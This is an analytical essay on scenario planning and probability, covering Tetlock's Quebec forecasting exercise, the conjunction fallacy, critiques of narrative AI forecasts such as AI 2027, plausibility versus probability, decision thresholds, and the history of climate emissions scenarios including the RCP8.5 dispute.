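The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts he called "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, generally forecast better than those he called "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

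*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes a scenario exercise that Tetlock gave to some experts when Quebec was considering independence. The experts first estimated whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100 per cent, as they should. They then judged many more specific futures that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. Their probabilities now added up to 158 per cent on average, and to 209 per cent for the experts Tetlock calls foxes. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes judging their own specialism were the most affected, and that in this exercise and another on the Japanese economy, experts raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen.

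Scaling the probabilities back to 100 per cent did not undo the distortion. In an example with figures invented to match the foxes' total, an expert starts with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 20 per cent chance that it breaks up. The exercise divides the break-up into many branches, each of which seems possible, and their probabilities add up to 129 per cent. With the original 80, the total is 209. Dividing everything by 2.09 leaves 38 per cent for staying together and 62 per cent for a break-up, so the chance of a break-up has tripled without any new evidence. In Tetlock's exercise, too, the foxes' adjusted estimates did not return to the original ones, and the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

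The loss of accuracy depended partly on how history turned out. Canada stayed together, but the 1995 referendum on Quebec's independence failed by only about one percentage point, and had it passed, experts who had raised the chance of a break-up would have looked more accurate. Probabilities that total 209 per cent, however, are a mistake whatever happens. Assigning numbers to dozens of branches is also more demanding than reading four or five stories. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who estimates probabilities from a scenario set, since the estimates may depend on how finely the set divides each kind of future. Britain's 2023 set, for instance, contained five troubling or disappointing futures and no largely benign one.

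### Do several scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. *Unpacking the Future*, which proposes a simple procedure for getting people to give wider ranges, notes that ranges meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time typically contain it only 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

In 1993 Schoemaker reported experiments in which MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. After working with several scenarios, they widened their ranges. He concluded that scenario planning seems to help by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. On this account, detail makes unusual futures seem more likely than they are, which offsets people's habit of ignoring them. The benefit therefore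 depends on the two errors being roughly the same size, and a planner cannot know whether they are.

Other experiments have not confirmed the result. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group. In a 1996 experiment that did have one, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who used one or more scenarios became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate.

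Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners, who were advising American agencies on plans for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. After considering several scenarios, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55 per cent of 343 judgements in one workshop and almost 70 per cent of 285 in another. But the increases and decreases in confidence roughly cancelled out, and average confidence in the second workshop was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. The studies had no control group because the agencies were using the workshops for real planning.

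The experts' answers halfway through the day are more relevant to narrative forecasts. The researchers had assigned each expert to one scenario, largely at random. The experts read about it, watched a video set in it and spent the morning discussing it. They were then asked again which investments the agency should make, but were not told to assume that their scenario would come true. Their opinion of an investment tended to rise if it had proved useful in their scenario and to fall if it had not. Some of this shift may reflect good arguments from colleagues, but it happened even though the experts knew that other groups were studying other futures. Someone who reads a single long story about AI has less to remind them that other futures are possible.

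### The case against narrative forecasts

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* turns the Poland result against futurists by inviting readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A narrative forecast joins many events, so the story as a whole is very unlikely.
2. Causes, motives and vivid scenes make readers think the story, or its ending, is likelier than the evidence supports.
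3. Readers neglect the futures that nobody has written out for them.
4. They therefore finish the story too sure of its ending, and may act on it.

The first step is true but proves little, because every specific future is improbable, including the one that will happen. An accurate month-by-month account of 2020 to 2022, written in 2019, would have looked absurd. It makes more sense to ask whether a story is more likely than other stories of equal detail.

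Defenders can also say that a narrative forecast is a claim about a type of future. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures, and thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, those events would take until the end of 2031. This defence is fair if readers can tell which details matter. The scenario would be right about the main thing if AI automated AI research and greatly sped up progress, even if China never stole a model. It would be wrong if progress hardly sped up after that automation. Authors could say in advance which details matter. Otherwise they can dismiss every failed detail as inessential, and no outcome would count against the forecast.

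Several routes may also lead to the same ending. If there are five mutually exclusive ways for people to lose control of AI, each with a 6 per cent chance, the total is 30 per cent, even though each story is unlikely on its own. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* gets the probability of only one route, which doesn't show that the ending is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman argue that judging by scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A single story can thus lead people to underestimate a danger. But AI progress can also stall in many ways, and a writer who lists only the routes to disaster leaves these out.

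The best argument for detail is that it exposes gaps in an idea, as the *AI 2027* team found when it tried to write a longer slowdown. This is a reason to write a detailed story, but less clearly a reason to publish it, since a team could publish only what it learned. Publishing the story does bring in outside critics, though. Precision also has value. As Tversky and Kahneman note, a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, even though the wider range is more likely to be right.

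An inflated probability does more or less harm depending on how people use the story. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are, and recommend treating forecasts of AGI the same way. A planner who does this can learn from *AI 2027* without believing it. But no government can prepare for everything, and officials who find one story especially convincing are likely to spend money preparing for it that was needed more for other dangers.

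The argument gives readers good reason not to treat a story's vividness as evidence, but it does not show that anyone should stop writing vivid stories. Its second and fourth steps are claims about readers that an experiment could test.

### An experiment on readers

Researchers could ask several hundred people for the probabilities that AI will fully automate coding by the end of 2028, between 2029 and 2035, and after 2035 or never. They would then randomly assign each person to read a narrative like *AI 2027*, a summary with the same claims, dates and reasons but no characters or scenes, or something unrelated. Everyone would answer again immediately after reading and a month later, when memories of the scenes had faded.

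If the narrative and the summary changed people's answers equally, the claims and reasons would account for the change, and the objection to stories would be much weaker. If the narrative changed them more, the difference would measure how much the story persuaded people without adding evidence. A fourth group could read an equally vivid story in which progress stalls, such as the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau. Carroll's election experiment suggests that readers would judge whichever outcome they read about to be more likely.

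Larger shifts alone would not prove that stories mislead, since readers may start out too sceptical and a story may bring them closer to the truth. The researchers should therefore add questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as scores on particular tests, and check which group's forecasts improved.

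## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The British and OECD scenario sets don't include probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues thought the course of AI was too uncertain to assign them. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 set, and argued that calculating them can't resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues adopted the OECD's four scenarios and called them all plausible. But people might call a scenario plausible because it has an even chance of happening, or only because nobody can rule it out.

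Defenders of this approach regard plausibility as distinct from probability, not as a vague form of it. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed rating possibilities by how surprised someone would be if they came true. Suppose five equally good candidates apply for a job. Nobody would be surprised if any one of them got it, so all five rate zero for surprise. Probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so each candidate gets 20 per cent. If a sixth equally good candidate applies, each probability drops to about 17 per cent, but the surprise ratings stay at zero.

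Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that Shackle's theory of potential surprise supports using plausibility instead of probability. Plausibility suits planners who expect to have missed some possibilities. Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for a similar reason, because they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes and nobody could write one for the distant future. The drawback is that a government with money for only one precaution can't choose between two scenarios that both have zero potential surprise, meaning that both seem entirely possible.

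### What numbers might spoil

Any probability for an AI scenario rests largely on opinion, and opinions about AI have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions that found no difference between experts' and non-experts' forecasts. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before.

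Planners in Wack's tradition also worry about how managers would use probabilities. If planners assign four scenarios probabilities of 55, 25, 15 and 5 per cent, a busy manager may plan for the first and ignore the rest, treating the set as a single forecast. Wack wanted managers to rethink how the oil market worked, but a manager who hears that a disruption has a 5 per cent chance may never ask what would cause it.

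These are real risks, but numbers can also help forecasters discuss where they disagree. For example, the month-by-month estimates that FutureSearch and Lifland made for *AI 2027* showed exactly which obstacles they disagreed about. They might never have found this out if both had just said "plausible".

The disagreement is partly between schools of scenario planning. Reviews summarised by Crawford describe intuitive logics as based on plausibility, the French *prospective* tradition as based on preference, and methods such as cross-impact analysis as based on probability. Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about emissions scenarios. Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both terms and concluded that planners should stop treating them as an either/or choice. They tentatively proposed various ways to combine the two.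 Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, ask how plausibility differs from probability, consistency and desirability, and how planners could evaluate it.

Officials find it hard to avoid judging likelihood. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most advanced AI until 2030, but in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Readers can infer that the office considers this scenario less likely than not, although it never says so.

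A set of scenarios without probabilities is also hard to update when new evidence arrives. By the time the OECD's paper appeared, AI had already passed the level described in its scenario where progress stalls. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level. The OECD could have lowered the scenario's probability if it had assigned one. Instead, it could only rewrite the scenario or leave it unchanged.

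### Costly decisions imply a probability

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would avert a loss of 50 that occurs in only one scenario. If that scenario has probability p, the precaution saves 50p on average, so it pays only if

50p > 10, or p > 0.2

In general, the threshold probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. A minister who weighs only these costs and refuses the precaution is acting as though the probability were below 0.2, even if nobody has stated one.

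The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the precaution works only half the time, it averts a loss of 25 on average and the threshold doubles to 0.4. If it also brings a benefit of 5 in every scenario, its net cost is 5 and the threshold falls to 0.1. A country that could never recover from the loss might count it as 100 instead of 50, which also gives a threshold of 0.1. Two ministers who agree on the probability can therefore still make different choices.

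Readers who get no probabilities have to supply their own, and the obvious default is to give each scenario the same one. The unweighted ranking method that Wright, Bradfield and Cairns recommended does this implicitly. The decision then depends on how many scenarios the authors happened to write. With four scenarios, each gets 25 per cent and the precaution looks worthwhile. With five, each gets 20 per cent and the precaution only breaks even, and with six it looks like a waste of money.

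A planner doesn't always need an exact probability, because an honest range of estimates shows whether people's disagreement affects the decision. If their estimates range from 0.3 to 0.6, the disagreement doesn't matter, because every figure is above the break-even point of 0.2. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the decision open, since the average result could be anything from a loss of 5 to a gain of 10. The planner then has to narrow the range or use another rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

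### A number needs a class of futures

Any single detailed storyline has a probability close to zero, so a useful probability must apply to a class of futures, such as all those in which AI outperforms experts by a certain date. For the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, every future must belong to exactly one class.

The British scenarios meet neither condition. The office says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios and could pass from one into another. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the world resembles Augmented Growth at some point before 2031 and a 40 per cent chance that it resembles Transformation Economy, with both figures including a 15 per cent chance that it resembles each in turn. The chance of at least one is 30 + 40 − 15 = 55 per cent. Adding the two gives 70 per cent because it counts the overlap twice. With five overlapping scenarios,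 the total could exceed 100 per cent without any mistake. It could also be less than 100 per cent, since some futures resemble none of the five.

The three levels of capability behind the British scenarios would make better classes. An analyst could set the date at the end of 2030 and apply the tests below in order.

| Class | Test | British scenarios at this level |
|---|---|---|
| High | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Take-Off |
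| Middle | AI fails the first test but matches most people at most mental tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Low | AI fails both tests | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |

The order makes the classes exclusive, and the last class makes them exhaustive because it covers everything left over, including a worldwide ban on AI. The analyst can then divide a class further. If the low class has a 40 per cent chance, and many companies and countries compete at the frontier in a quarter of those futures, the chance of a world broadly like Open Frontier is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. Someone would still have to define "virtually all" and "most" before anyone could check the forecast.

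The OECD's scenarios need similar work. They don't cover every plausible future, and their time horizons for 2030 are single values rather than ranges, such as 2 days and 24 days, so a horizon of 10 days belongs to neither scenario until someone sets a boundary between them.

A quicker solution is to ask which scenario will match the world most closely, since every future has a closest match. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists gave a moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance of matching 2030 best and a rapid one 14 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent for a slow one. That 39 per cent includes the chance of a complete halt, however much progress the slow scenario describes, so it doesn't show how likely a halt is.

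The meaning of a forecast also depends on the exact question. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. On average, experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that a rapid scenario fitted best, and 28 per cent to choose a slow one. These figures are expected vote shares, so they don't show how likely either scenario is to win the vote. An expert who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" expects it to lose, but would give the same answer as an expert who sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that no one will.

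### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues object that a bare "20 per cent chance" doesn't much help decision-makers, who need to know whether their actions would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. For example, it asked for the probability that AI progress would then speed up more than threefold.

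Conditional forecasts can help even when people disagree about how likely the condition is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected job retraining to raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million Americans, in a rapid-progress scenario. A government could design the programme now and expand it only if progress turned out to be rapid. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected different rates of progress. Most of that disagreement would therefore remain even if the experts agreed on the probability of each scenario.

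A conditional forecast can differ from an estimate of what an action would cause. Forecasters might give a higher chance of a serious AI accident in futures with a safety treaty than in futures without one, because accidents frighten governments into signing treaties. An official could misread this as evidence that treaties cause accidents. To estimate the treaty's effect, forecasters would have to compare futures that were alike until the moment of signing.

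### Clusters of smaller questions

Forecasters do best on narrow questions with clear answers, while scenario planners care about broad ones. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock proposed using clusters of narrow questions that together bear on a broad one. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) applied this to scenarios in *A Better Crystal Ball*. One of their examples used four futures for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse. Questions pointing towards triumph included whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023.

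Each question must pass the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will AI transform work?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "transform" means. Question clusters are also more useful than ordinary early-warning signs because planners can act on a change in the forecast before the event happens. If good forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of China taking Taiwan from 10 to 20 per cent, the US Navy would want to know at once.

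For AI, a cluster of questions could help tell Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. The two scenarios have the same AI capabilities, so the useful questions are about companies and governments. The percentages below are invented.

| Question about the end of 2028 | Chance of "yes" if Augmented Growth is coming | Chance of "yes" if Transformation Economy is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least three Five Eyes governments adopted the same AI safety standard? | 40% | 10% |
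| Do two American companies receive over 70% of world revenue from AI models? | 30% | 60% |
| Is the UK's official unemployment rate at least one percentage point higher than at the end of 2026? | 20% | 50% |
| Has METR measured a time horizon above 1,000 hours? | 70% | 70% |

Suppose a planner considers only these two futures, thinks them equally likely, and sees a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the others. Each answer multiplies the odds of Augmented Growth by the chance of that answer in Augmented Growth divided by its chance in Transformation Economy:

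60/90 × 30/60 × 20/50 × 70/70 ≈ 0.13

The odds of Augmented Growth fall from 1 to 0.13, so its probability falls from 50 to 12 per cent. The last question, about a 1,000-hour horizon, does not change the odds because "yes" is equally likely in both futures.

This calculation treats the answers as independent evidence. If two dominant companies sold cheap AI agents that put people out of work, a planner who already knew about the companies would learn less from the unemployment figures. If the figures added nothing, the probability would be 25 per cent, not 12. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend choosing varied questions, partly to avoid giving one signpost too much weight.

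Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman (2026) turned the proposal into a procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team breaks its scenarios down into driving forces and observable signals, writes questions about the signals, and prioritizes those whose answers would be most informative. When a question resolves against one of a scenario's assumptions, the team re-examines the scenario. The work came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected forecasts from several thousand people and has now closed.

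The weak point is the link between the small questions and the large one. Nobody can check the percentages in the table until the scenarios' date arrives. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than guesswork three to five years ahead. Clusters are therefore better suited to scenarios for 2030 than to ones that run to 2040.

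### RAND's advice to plan without settling the odds

Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Governments would use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, especially difficult ones nobody has prepared for, rather than build policy around a particular date.

Some preparations make sense on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Others depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, assume that powerful AI is coming soon. For these, the RAND team wants governments to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. It warns against making the response automatic, because AI has already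 passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little.

This approach avoids a long argument about dates, but it still depends on rough probabilities. Sarma and colleagues concede that the threat of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones. The probability estimate matters more when the precaution is expensive. A precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 50 is worth taking if the scenario has more than a 2 per cent chance, so people with very different views of AI could agree to draw up a contingency plan. If the precaution costs 25, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A government considering something as expensive as a long halt to AI training therefore has to argue about whether the probability exceeds the threshold, not just whether the scenario is plausible.

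## What climate scenarios show about linking stories to models

Climate researchers have argued about probabilities for longer than AI forecasters have, and they also had to be more exact about what a scenario contains. A climate model needs the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted each year to 2100, along with figures for methane, soot and forest area. Researchers therefore worked out ways to turn stories such as "countries turn inward and burn more coal" into numbers, and thousands of studies now start from the same few scenarios.

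### Story and simulation

*Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (Alcamo, 2001) describes a method called *story-and-simulation*. A panel of officials, experts and other interested people writes the storylines. A smaller team turns each one into model inputs, such as population, income and crop yields. Modellers run the models, and the panel then revises the stories where the results contradict them. The cycle can repeat several times before outsiders review the scenarios.

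Suppose a storyline has a dry region becoming a major grain exporter by 2050. If a water model shows that the region's rivers can't irrigate enough cropland, the panel has to drop the exports or explain where the water comes from. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a global study completed in 2005, used several models this way. Its teams gave the models consistent inputs and "soft-linked" them, passing results from one to the next without merging the programs.

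The weak point in linking stories to models is the translation of words into numbers. Two modellers can follow the same story, but if one takes "rapid growth" to mean 2 per cent a year and the other takes it to mean 3 per cent, the first economy grows about fivefold in 80 years and the second almost elevenfold. The choice of model also affects the results. *Diversifying models for analysing global change scenarios* put established storylines into the FeliX model. The stories stayed consistent across sectors, but the numbers differed from those of other models.

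The numbers used to translate a story into a model can also become outdated. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that a 2024 update raised the projected 2100 population by a billion, to 9.9 billion, in a storyline where current trends broadly continue, though the story itself stayed much the same.

### From SRES to the newest set

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) in 2000. Its four storylines paired either a globalising or a regional world with either economic or environmental priorities. Six modelling groups turned them into 40 scenarios, none of which included new climate policy. According to a passage reproduced in Science of Doom's *Opinions and Perspectives* (2019), the set covered the range in existing research and left out only outlying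 "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios.

The work ran in sequence, so people studying floods or harvests had to wait for the storylines, then the emissions, then the climate models. To save time, researchers began the next set of scenarios with the physics instead of the storylines. These were the four *representative concentration pathways* (RCPs), published in 2011. Each is labelled by its radiative forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance) in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. Climate modellers could start at once while other teams worked out what kinds of society might produce each level.

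Those teams produced five *shared socioeconomic pathways* (SSPs): sustainability (SSP1), middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). They differ in how hard it would be for each society to cut emissions and adapt to warming. According to Carbon Brief, a climate science website, the pathways led to between 3.1 and 5.1 °C of warming by 2100 without climate policy.

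The two sets combine in a matrix, with societies along one side and forcing levels along the other. SSP1-2.6, for example, is a sustainable society that holds forcing to 2.6 W/m². To fill a cell, modellers take a society and raise the price of carbon until its emissions fall to the required level. Some cells stay empty because no plausible policy reaches the forcing level, which shows that meeting a climate goal can depend on a society's politics. A world of resurgent nationalism, for instance, might be unable to keep warming well below 2 °C at any carbon price.

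*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set of climate scenarios. CMIP coordinates the world's climate modelling centres, and this is its seventh round. The designers wrote mostly qualitative descriptions of seven scenarios, asked modelling teams for several numerical versions of each, and then chose one version of each as the "marker" for the climate models to use. The warming figures below are Hausfather's medians from a simple climate model, with 5–95 per cent ranges. Results from the full models are not yet available.

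| Scenario | What happens | CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Countries roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
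| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as possible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The warming ranges for High and Medium overlap heavily, so a world with Medium emissions and a sensitive climate could end up hotter than one with High emissions and a less sensitive climate. The modelling teams also found that regional rivalry and fossil-fuelled growth could lead to similar total emissions, so the kind of society can't be inferred from emissions alone. They based High on rivalry because adapting would be harder in such a world, which makes the scenario more useful for studying climate damage.

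As a simplification, all seven scenarios assume that climate change does no harm to harvests, economies or people. Van Vuuren and colleagues left the damage out because other researchers use the scenarios to calculate it, and would otherwise count it twice. They acknowledge that the High scenario is therefore plausible only if 3 °C of warming does not disrupt the society causing it.

### The 2001 dispute over probabilities

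In 2001 the IPCC used the SRES scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. The SRES team had refused to call any scenario more likely than another. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge a danger from a range alone. He argued that if the experts gave no odds, people who knew less would supply their own.

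He also showed that even if every scenario is equally likely, the temperatures in the resulting range are not necessarily equally likely. An invented example has three emissions paths of 1, 2 and 3 units, and three equally likely climates that warm by 1, 1.5 or 2 °C per unit. The nine possible results are 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4.5 and 6 °C. Only three of the nine exceed 3.5 °C, though someone who saw only the range of 1 to 6 °C might put the chance at half. Without the lowest emissions path, three of the six remaining results would exceed 3.5 °C.

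Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions also depend on what people decide to do. Social trends don't vary independently. Low birth rates rarely occur with high infant mortality, for example, so an analyst can't draw each input independently at random and count the results. They feared that invented probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind expert opinion.

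The argument about linked trends rules out one way of calculating probabilities, but an analyst could still assign probabilities to whole scenarios, which already keep linked trends together. The argument about human choice is harder to answer, because a government that asks how likely high emissions are is partly asking what it will do itself. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating emissions under a stated policy, which is roughly how the new Medium scenario works.

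Schneider's prediction about users came true almost immediately. Also in July 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90 per cent range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C in *Science*. They assumed that all the SRES scenarios were equally likely.

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new set, take a position between the two sides. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, which makes plausibility a loose judgement of probability. They designed the highest and lowest scenarios to push the limits of what is plausible, so they expect people to consider these less likely than the middle ones. But they don't assign probabilities because, they say, published attempts to do so rely on methods and judgements that the field doesn't widely share.

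### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The most damaging misreading of a climate scenario concerned RCP8.5, the highest of the four concentration pathways. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) places it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available when its developers chose it. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Those increases seemed less strange in 2011 than they do now. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) notes that emissions had risen by 30 per cent over the previous decade and coal use by nearly half.

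The other three pathways all assumed some climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show a world without any had only RCP8.5 to use. Many papers called it "business as usual", as though it were where the world was heading. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The name added to the problem because "8.5" refers to the amount of forcing, with no indication of how unusual that amount would be.

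In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario. In a *Nature* comment, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting it as the most likely outcome. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so the scenario was becoming less believable each year. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

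Gavin Schmidt (2020), replying in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this changed much of substance. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a *Wall Street Journal* article had already used an earlier version of the argument to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Others argued that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than the scenarios assumed, so lower human emissions might still lead to high forcing.

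Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5. According to the Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm worked, the scenario was within 1 per cent of actual cumulative emissions since 2005 and best matched projected emissions up to 2050 under current and stated policies. But McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions in the past decade have tracked RCP4.5 more closely.

The first of Schwalm's findings is compatible with this, because a change in yearly emissions takes time to make much difference to a running total. Suppose a scenario and the real world both emit 350 billion tonnes over ten years. Over the next five, the scenario's yearly emissions climb from 41 to 45 billion tonnes while the world's stay at 40. The totals are then 565 and 550 billion tonnes, less than 3 per cent apart, although the scenario's yearly emissions are by then an eighth higher. A close match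 between the totals so far is therefore poor evidence about emissions in 2100.

By 2022 the IPCC had concluded, in a passage quoted by Climate Matters, that such scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but that nobody should present them as business as usual. In April 2026 van Vuuren and colleagues went further, saying that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, are implausible given the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They also state that the High scenario is not business as usual and that the Medium scenario is not the most likely one.

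The political reaction that Mann had worried about came in May 2025, when a White House order listed the use of RCP8.5 among examples of misleading science by federal agencies. A year later President Trump wrote that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, and it hadn't designed the scenario. But the 2025 order was accurate in its narrower complaint that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

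Experts still disagree about how much credit climate policy deserves. Chris Smith, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a believable future in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues think a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, though a doubling was. RCP8.5 is about 1.7 °C warmer than the new Medium scenario. The average no-policy scenario in the research literature reached about 3.5 °C, 0.7 °C above Medium. By that measure, 0.7 °C of the difference is progress and the other 1 °C comes from using an extreme case as the baseline. Progress may account for somewhat more, since many of those no-policy scenarios date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean energy prices.

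The temperatures that the retired scenario made familiar are still possible. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the WCRP, the research programme that runs CMIP, notes that warming could still pass 4 °C by 2100 if the climate proves highly sensitive to greenhouse gases. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at one in four even in the Medium scenario.

### What AI researchers could borrow

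A shared set of scenarios lets researchers produce compatible results without working together. If a crop scientist and a flood engineer both use SSP2-4.5, a government can combine their findings, because both assume the same population, income and warming. AI research has no equivalent, so a study of jobs and a study of cyberattacks under "rapid progress" may assume quite different AI systems.

AI scenario work has no agreed set of inputs for models. The closest is the OECD's four scenarios for the speed of AI progress, which the International AI Safety Report also uses. The Centre for Future Generations based its "reference scenarios" partly on the SSPs. It also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Members of the network criticise one another's drafts.

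A shared set of AI scenarios could copy the climate matrix. The rows would be a few dated paths for AI capabilities, like the OECD's, and the columns would be ways society might respond, such as companies using AI to expand or to replace staff. Researchers studying tax revenue and researchers studying retraining could then work from the same cell.

Some economists already run a growth model under several AI trajectories. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank human tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over harder ones as technology advances. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity, because machines eventually reach it. The research group Epoch AI released a model called GATE in 2025 and describes it as an "integrated assessment model",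 a term from climate research. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, and the resulting rise in output funds more investment. The models behind AI 2027 also link a story to calculations, though they mostly cover the speed of AI research.

The translation problem is at least as bad here. Suppose a storyline has AI automating "most office work", the automated tasks become almost free, and every product still needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If AI automates a share f of the work, output per worker can grow by a factor of at most

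1 ÷ (1 − f)

because people still have to do the rest. A modeller who takes "most" to mean 60 per cent gets a factor of 2.5, and one who takes it to mean 90 per cent gets 10.

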